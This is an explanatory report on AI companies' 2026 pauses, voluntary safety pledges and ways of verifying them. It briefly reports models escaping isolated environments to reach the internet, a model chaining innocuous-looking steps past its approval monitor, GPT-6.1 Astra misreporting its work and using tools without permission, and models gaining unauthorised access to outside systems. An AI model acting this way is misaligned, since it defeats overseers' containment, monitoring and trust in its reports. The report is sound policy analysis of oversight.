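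OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. The two events were separate, although headlines connected them. The pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It was broader than the two-week summer pause, which applied only to reinforcement learning on certain models.

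The halt procedures that OpenAI introduced in August failed during the September escape. Under those rules, a likely breach of an important security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, about two hours later than the rules allowed.

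On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Training no longer has live access to the internet, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached it anyway. The 35-second limit would have helped little in September if nobody had given the order. The automatic stop addresses that problem more directly, provided it works better than the previous automatic stop.

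A fast halt procedure matters for pause commitments because a company that cannot reliably stop a single job may also struggle to pause all its training. But executives may take weeks to decide whether a threshold calls for a pause, even though staff can then carry out the decision in 35 seconds.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". According to TechSpot, OpenAI first had to validate its fixes and finish further adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break the defences. Training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause. The company abandoned the run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new one with additional alignment work.

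OpenAI ended the pause before it had found every flaw. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company's own models, when set to attack its defences, had found ways out of isolated environments and new routes to the internet. A company can hardly wait until no flaws remain, since its models may keep finding more. But OpenAI decided for itself how many were acceptable, and outsiders learned about the restart only three weeks later.

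OpenAI describes a separate pause in the internal deployment of a model built to work on tasks for a long time. The model could find and exploit blind spots in the system that approved its actions, taking steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company rebuilt its safeguards to monitor the whole sequence of actions. This pause affected a model staff were already using, whereas the September stop also interrupted training.

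### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, while its training was paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

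OpenAI shelved its newest AI model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

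This decision is easy to confuse with the September stop because they came close together and OpenAI gave up a model each time. The model that escaped in September was an internal research model in training, while GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly ready for customers. OpenAI also gave different reasons for the two decisions. Its researchers had found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before release, so this is the only one of OpenAI's main decisions that did not follow a security failure or a possible Critical capability.

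It is also the best evidence that OpenAI will give up something valuable for safety. The company had finished most of the expensive work and planned to launch within weeks. It could have released the model with extra monitoring or a warning, as companies often do with imperfect products. But businesses do not want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so releasing it might have lost OpenAI customers. The company's commercial interests therefore favored much the same decision as its concern for safety.

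The comparison with the previous model suggests a simple rule that a company should not release a model less aligned than the one it replaces. This rule is easier to apply than a capability threshold, because the company can run the same tests on both models and does not need to decide what counts as human-level. But it would allow the release of a model that was only slightly better aligned and far more capable, which could be more dangerous overall. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what standard a model must meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

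Cancelling the release also did not slow development. OpenAI turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers got a better model after a delay of perhaps a month.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

According to Axios, Anthropic said on August 14 that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

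By November, Anthropic had nevertheless decided to delay pretraining by at least six weeks and to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards the laws he proposes, and says he hopes to formalise the measures over time. For now, then, Anthropic could end the waiting period without breaking a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A delay before training starts is particularly hard to verify. OpenAI stopped jobs that were already running, so it had records of what it had interrupted, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the company would otherwise have begun pretraining, or whether it would have been ready. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points", but he does not estimate the loss from this delay. It is also unknown how the company used the computing power it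 had set aside. If that went to other capabilities research, Anthropic gave up less and the delay achieved less.

The table below gives Lifland's median estimates of the delays from these measures and the assumptions behind them. The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI R&D. The second is an AI that outperforms top experts and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

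| Measure | Assumption | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as in Amodei's legislative proposal | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Happens once, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

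The figures are highly uncertain, and they depend on the AI Futures Project's broader view that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. If progress stalls for other reasons, limiting the use of models for research will make less difference.

A 14-day wait, repeated for every new model, adds up to a delay of only two weeks, not the 84 days Häggström counted for six such waits. Researchers carry on with the previous model during each wait, so the company loses only the extra progress that the new one would have brought.

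Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. Researchers who wait 14 days for it do work that would have taken 7 days with the new model, so they lose 7 days. If the new model makes research only 25% faster, the same work would have taken 11.2 days, so they lose 2.8 days. Over six generations, that comes to about 17 days. This simplifies how progress works, and Lifland's model is more elaborate, but it shows why the total delay can be so much smaller than the sum of the waits, and why a wait delays research more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

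A longer wait also means that a company's researchers spend more of their time working with older models. If the company finishes a new model every two months, a 14-day wait keeps them on the previous model for about a quarter of the time. A wait of 60 days or more would keep them at least one generation behind all the time. This would give safety researchers longer to study each model before the company used it to build another.

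The six-week pretraining delay has a small effect for a similar reason. It postpones one input to progress while reinforcement learning, experiments and work on better methods continue, and these make up for all but two or three of the 42 days. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic used it to prevent the theft of its next model, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities would not include. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice, since a company that has tried a short wait should find it easier to introduce a longer one.

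### Whether the pauses were cheap or forced

None of these companies stopped because a model had reached human-level capability. OpenAI released Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had slowed the model's development because of its cyber abilities, but did not treat the AGI era as a reason to stop. Anthropic's pretraining delay became public in the same month that the company announced it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but Amodei did not say that the threshold had triggered the delay.

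Sceptics can reasonably argue that the pauses required little sacrifice. OpenAI paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, and kept selling its existing products. In August, smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. Axios wrote at the time that both leading companies were slowing some work "but neither is stopping". Astra reached the market less than four weeks after OpenAI first raised the alarm.

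The pauses also look partly forced. A company whose models keep escaping cannot sensibly continue the same tests until it has fixed its containment. OpenAI was also under public pressure, and the attack on Hugging Face led to a Senate investigation. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior staff with safety roles had recently left.

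Forced pauses still show what kinds of pressure work. OpenAI acted within weeks because of a visible attack and the risk of losing staff. Both pressures depend on people seeing that something has gone wrong. If a model became good enough to replace the company's researchers, there might be no victim, no investigation and nothing obvious to repair. The events of 2026 therefore give little reason to expect the same response when a model reaches a human-level threshold.

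The sceptical reading fits some cases less well than others. No accident forced OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and the hold on its largest training run lasted beyond the first repairs. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the pause well by that standard. Its new monitoring and isolation were real improvements, but a model still escaped on September 20, about three weeks after the largest run restarted.

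OpenAI paused some of its training in August while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This is also some evidence against the argument that competition makes any lone pause impossible. There is no sign that OpenAI suffered lasting commercial damage, which is what one would expect if a company loses little by slowing down for a few weeks, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. It is unclear what OpenAI would have done if the repairs had taken six months and Anthropic had released three new models in that time.

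The pauses also gave rivals little chance to follow. OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause apparently after it had ended. It announced the September stop five days after the escape, and announced the restart 22 days after it happened. Anthropic did not announce its pretraining delay in advance either. Irving's proposal for a pause that ends if nobody follows can work only if rivals know about the pause while it is under way.

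## How other voluntary pledges have been kept

Few pause commitments have been triggered, so there is little evidence of whether companies keep them. But AI companies have made many other voluntary promises since 2018, and outsiders can check some of these against what the companies did. Biologists and chemical manufacturers have also tried to restrain themselves without a law, and the biologists were more successful.

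### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies' promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), protecting unreleased weights, labeling AI-generated audio and images, and publishing reports on significant new models. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues.

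None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could find an alarming ability, report it, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came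 from vague promises, such as "protecting children", that didn't specify what would count.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. This is mildly encouraging because the companies nearest the frontier are the ones that would have to keep a pause commitment, though they also have more staff to write public documents.

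| Commitment | Average score | Where companies gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies without audio or image models got the points automatically |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
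| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens to understand AI |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
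| Protect unreleased weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The two figures for weight security differ because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently. In their summary, they list it among the companies that scored zero, but in their detailed results they give it full marks. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business or required no action. Reporting what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. The excellent result for labelling partly reflects companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label, although the eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%. Securing model weights, by contrast, costs money, slows down researchers and brings in no customers.

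The study scores companies on what they disclosed rather than what they did, which is its main limitation. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, even though describing its defences could help a thief. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies never agreed to make this evidence public. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Finally, the scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did.

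### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise much closer to a pause. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

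The pause commitment signed in Seoul has a clear action and a rough condition for resuming work, which is that a company's safeguards keep the risk below the threshold. Each company defines its own trigger and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Anthropic did explain why it removed its pause clause in 2026, but a policy that requires a delay only in a few cases is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

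The companies had pledged to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks in September 2024. Several more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the summit, and xAI published a draft. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), updated on February 7, records that four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty.

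By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That left eight signatories without one, nine months after the deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, along with Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung. Some of these companies had less to cover in a framework. Inflection, for example, had largely given up trying to build frontier models by the end of 2024.

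Three-fifths of the signatories published a document, which was the easiest part of the promise to keep. It is harder to determine how many set thresholds that anyone could test, but this matters more because the companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On quantitative thresholds for risk, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. OpenAI was unusual in setting a numerical threshold for self-improvement, the fivefold speedup described earlier. No company scored above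 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

The promise to halt was also weak in most of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest mark on this point, 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, while most of the other eight companies scored 25% or less. The study used a version of Anthropic's policy that still included the pause. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

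These are harsh standards for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the benchmark to show how far AI companies are from mature industries, and a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But a low score for untestable thresholds does not depend much on the benchmark, because the companies had promised testable ones. The problem seems to have persisted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can justify the release it wants while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors.

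xAI shows how a late framework can also become a weaker one. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework followed in August, without those thresholds. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the test results had anything to do with the change, but the model never had to face the thresholds as binding rules.

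### OpenAI's promises on computing power and rivals

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the same four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. Some of them said the company had never made clear how it would calculate that share.

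OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. When US senators asked about the 20% that summer, the company replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety in general. Under the wider reading, it could count work on ChatGPT's content filters toward the 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check whether it kept the promise under either reading.

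The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has acquired far more since. If its total grew threefold every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI fell short at a time when every team in the company wanted more chips, even though the promised amount was a quickly shrinking share of its total.

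In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. Keeping this promise would require a far greater sacrifice. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusually specific, and like a pause commitment, it requires a company to give up a race for the sake of safety.

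There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever considered the condition met. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors seem to have been looking for new leadership rather than applying the Charter.

By late 2026, the condition had arguably been met. Anthropic had announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and it has published more about safety than most companies. OpenAI has apparently not explained publicly why the clause would not apply. It could say, for example, that it was at least as close to AGI as Anthropic, since it had welcomed the public to the "AGI era" in September, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to deserve its help. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that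 OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are.

### Safety reports that came late

Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company has published a safety report, because they know when it released the model. Several large companies failed to publish one on time in 2025, after the period that Wang and colleagues studied.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and risks) about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In the 2023 White House text, companies promised reports for all significant public releases of models stronger than their previous best, without distinguishing experimental releases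 from general ones. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the Gemini 2.5 Pro release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This explanation is better than Google's, since OpenAI already had stronger models and the 2023 promise covered only models more powerful than a company's current best. It also shows that a company that releases many models can decide which of them the promise covers.

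xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through, because the company had committed in its framework to share the results of evaluations. xAI gave no formal explanation at the time, though its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The card came out about six weeks after the model.

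A safety report takes some staff time, which is a trivial expense for companies of this size. But if the report is due on the day of release, the company may have to hold the model back until the report is finished, perhaps while a rival is launching something similar. All three companies were unwilling to wait, though Google and xAI did eventually publish their reports.

### The White House Accord of 2026

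On September 29, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked outside systems, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

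Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties, and its signatories had largely written it themselves. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, but they did not sign it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

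The Accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. In December they agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column of the table below describes what an outsider could learn from each item.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, if the company discloses it, but not how much power it has |
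| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company has published one, and how specific it is |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Little, because the company promises only to aim for it |

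These dates are an improvement on 2023, when Wang and colleagues had to invent their own tests for whether a company had kept its promises. Anyone will be able to ask on January 1 who a company's auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not promised to publish the results. Some of the items will also require almost no change from the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic already have teams that monitor safety and outside evaluators who examine their models.

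The Accord contains no promise to pause. The board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems the auditors find, but the company can presumably keep training while it does so. The signatories could therefore meet every deadline without giving up any freedom to continue.

### Two pauses that scientists kept

Biologists have voluntarily stopped their own work at least twice. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that this might create a new germ or spread a gene for cancer. In July 1974, eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would insert DNA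 from animal viruses.

By most accounts, researchers everywhere complied with the pause, which had lasted about seven months when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They concluded that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

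The influenza pause followed a public outcry over experiments that came to light in 2011. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed the risks.

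In January 2012, leading flu researchers pledged to pause work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible for 60 days. The pause lasted just over a year, and there were no reports of anyone breaking it. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their rules, and said that scientists elsewhere, including those with US funding, should wait.

Both pauses were a real sacrifice for scientists, who compete to publish first. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the central technique for recombinant DNA, signed the 1974 letter themselves. But each pause covered only a few types of experiment, so researchers could continue their other work. The pauses also began immediately, so nobody had to decide later whether a threshold had been reached.

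A later episode suggests that researchers are less likely to respect limits when money is involved. By 1977, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which was expected to become the first major product of the new biotechnology industry. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for this work. The researchers blamed a misunderstanding, destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with an approved version. The team had broken rules that were binding under its grant, only a few years after the field had honoured the moratorium, which was a request.

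Scientists have not always kept to voluntary limits. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies. Nearly everyone else had followed the norm, but one small team, working largely in secret, was able to break it.

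### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Responsible Care is a closer match for AI in that its members were companies competing for customers. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely, but for many years no outsider had to certify that they did.

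*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using US federal data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

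*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013), a later study, found even worse results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and weighted their emissions by toxicity. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants whose owners did not take part. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. Membership may have raised pollution by reducing the pressure on companies from regulators and neighbours.

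Responsible Care shows why signing a pledge should not be taken as evidence of conduct. Every member had promised to improve, yet companies that had made no such promise were doing at least as well. This does not prove that voluntary AI commitments make companies less careful. Nobody can run the same comparison for AI developers, because there is no equivalent of the federal emissions data for them.

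### What the kept pledges shared

Both biology pauses were easier to arrange because few people led the work and most of them knew one another. Eleven signatures were enough to give the 1974 letter the authority of the field, and two laboratories had done the flu experiments that caused the alarm. Frontier AI is also a small field, with six signatories to the Accord. But Chinese developers take no part in it, and the heads of the leading American companies trust one another much less than the biologists did.

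The biologists also had a reason to make their work public. Scientists earn credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause in secret would have gained little until they revealed it, and would then have faced their colleagues' anger. After He Jiankui announced his work, his university dismissed him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, though he later returned to gene-editing research. An AI company, by contrast, can benefit from a secret model immediately by using it for research. The public learned of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 only days or weeks after they began, and a breach of a promised pause could stay hidden for longer.

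Visibility may not be enough, however, unless someone is willing and able to punish violations. Anyone could look up the emissions of Responsible Care members, but the programme did not work because nobody used the data to punish the laggards. In biology, the NIH supported both pauses and could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored the precautions. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who have mostly paid them to go faster, and the US government has so far refused to slow the industry down.

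Finally, both pauses were short, and researchers knew roughly what would end them. Seven months was enough to organise the Asilomar meeting and agree on precautions that laboratories could already put in place. An AI pause of a few weeks to repair a test environment would also be short and have a clear end. A pause near human-level capability might not, because researchers disagree about whether making such models safe would take months or many years. AI development shares the small number of actors and, for modest pauses, the short duration, but it largely lacks the visibility and the funders' backing.

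### Cheap promises and costly ones

The table sorts the main pledges by what keeping them would cost.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Almost none, and good publicity | All 16 companies did so |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Staff time | 12 of 20 by November 2025, some of them late |
| Publish a safety report with each major release | Staff time, and sometimes a later launch | Often late or missing in 2025 |
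| Set thresholds that others can test (Seoul) | Freedom to decide later | Mostly not done |
| Give 20% of 2023 computing power to superalignment | Chips that other teams wanted | Not kept, according to Fortune's sources |
| Withhold models above the risk threshold (Seoul) | Sales and competitive position | Hard to judge, because most thresholds are vague |
| Stop competing with a safer project (OpenAI's Charter) | Most of the business | Never invoked |
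| Recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses | Months of delay, shared by all rivals | Kept |
| Responsible Care | Continuing expense for each member | Members did no better than non-members |

Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them, though often late. They did worse on promises that affected launch dates and computing power, which they compete over. There is no clear case of an AI company giving up a competitive position because of an earlier promise. OpenAI sacrificed something with its pauses in 2026, but accidents and new evidence of danger prompted them more than an old pledge did.

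The biologists did give up a competitive position, but their rivals gave it up at the same time. A scientist who obeyed the moratorium lost seven months but did not fall behind, much like the companies in a mutual pause. Anthropic's old promise, by contrast, would have required it to stop while others continued. This history therefore offers some hope for a joint pause by all the leading developers, but very little for a pause by one company alone.

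It also suggests that a good record of keeping easy promises is a poor guide to whether a company will keep hard ones. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study, which covered a period that included the months when the company was reportedly refusing its Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

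## Verification, coordination and law

An AI company's promise to pause can fail because the trigger is unclear, because the company itself judges whether the trigger has been reached, because it fears that rivals will carry on, or because it amends the promise before reaching the trigger. Inspectors, joint pledges and laws each address some of these weaknesses. The weakest of these measures need only a company's consent, while the strongest need action by Congress or an agreement with China.

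### What outsiders would need to see

A large training run leaves physical traces because thousands of chips constantly exchange data and draw a great deal of power. Scheduling software also records which job each group of chips is running. An inspector with a full list of a company's chips, including rented ones, could compare the list with these records and confirm that no large training run was still under way.

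The list would have to be nearly complete. Suppose a company has a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and hides 2% of them. Running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, those 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 60 times the limit that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed for a worldwide halt.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks from the outside like serving customers. AI-led research is even harder to detect. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. Both uses run the same model on the same chips and differ only in purpose. An inspector would have to read samples of what staff ask the model to do, and know enough about AI research to recognise capabilities work described as something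 else.

An outsider would need to see Anthropic's earlier plans and its bookings for computing power to confirm that the company moved its next pretraining run from November to January.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access close to that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

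Anthropic set out its terms the next month in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six METR employees this kind of access and cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

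Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish its findings. Redactions can weaken even that power, and they removed the bulk of the most informative evidence from METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace of research. Delays in publishing also make it harder for rivals to respond to a pause.

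Evaluators can miss work on computers they do not know about, research that staff have mislabelled, and sabotage by a model that is good at hiding it. At OpenAI, a question can also fall outside the agreed scope. Still, somebody who reads internal messages and talks to staff every week has a fair chance of noticing if a company continues a large project it said it had stopped, because hundreds of people would have to keep quiet about it.

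Embedded evaluators mainly fix the problem of companies judging themselves. They can also reassure rivals if they publish their findings quickly. They do not make a vague trigger clearer, and if a company rewrites its promise, they can report the change but not prevent it.

### Coordinated pausing

An evaluator's report might do more if it stopped several companies at once. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

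1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
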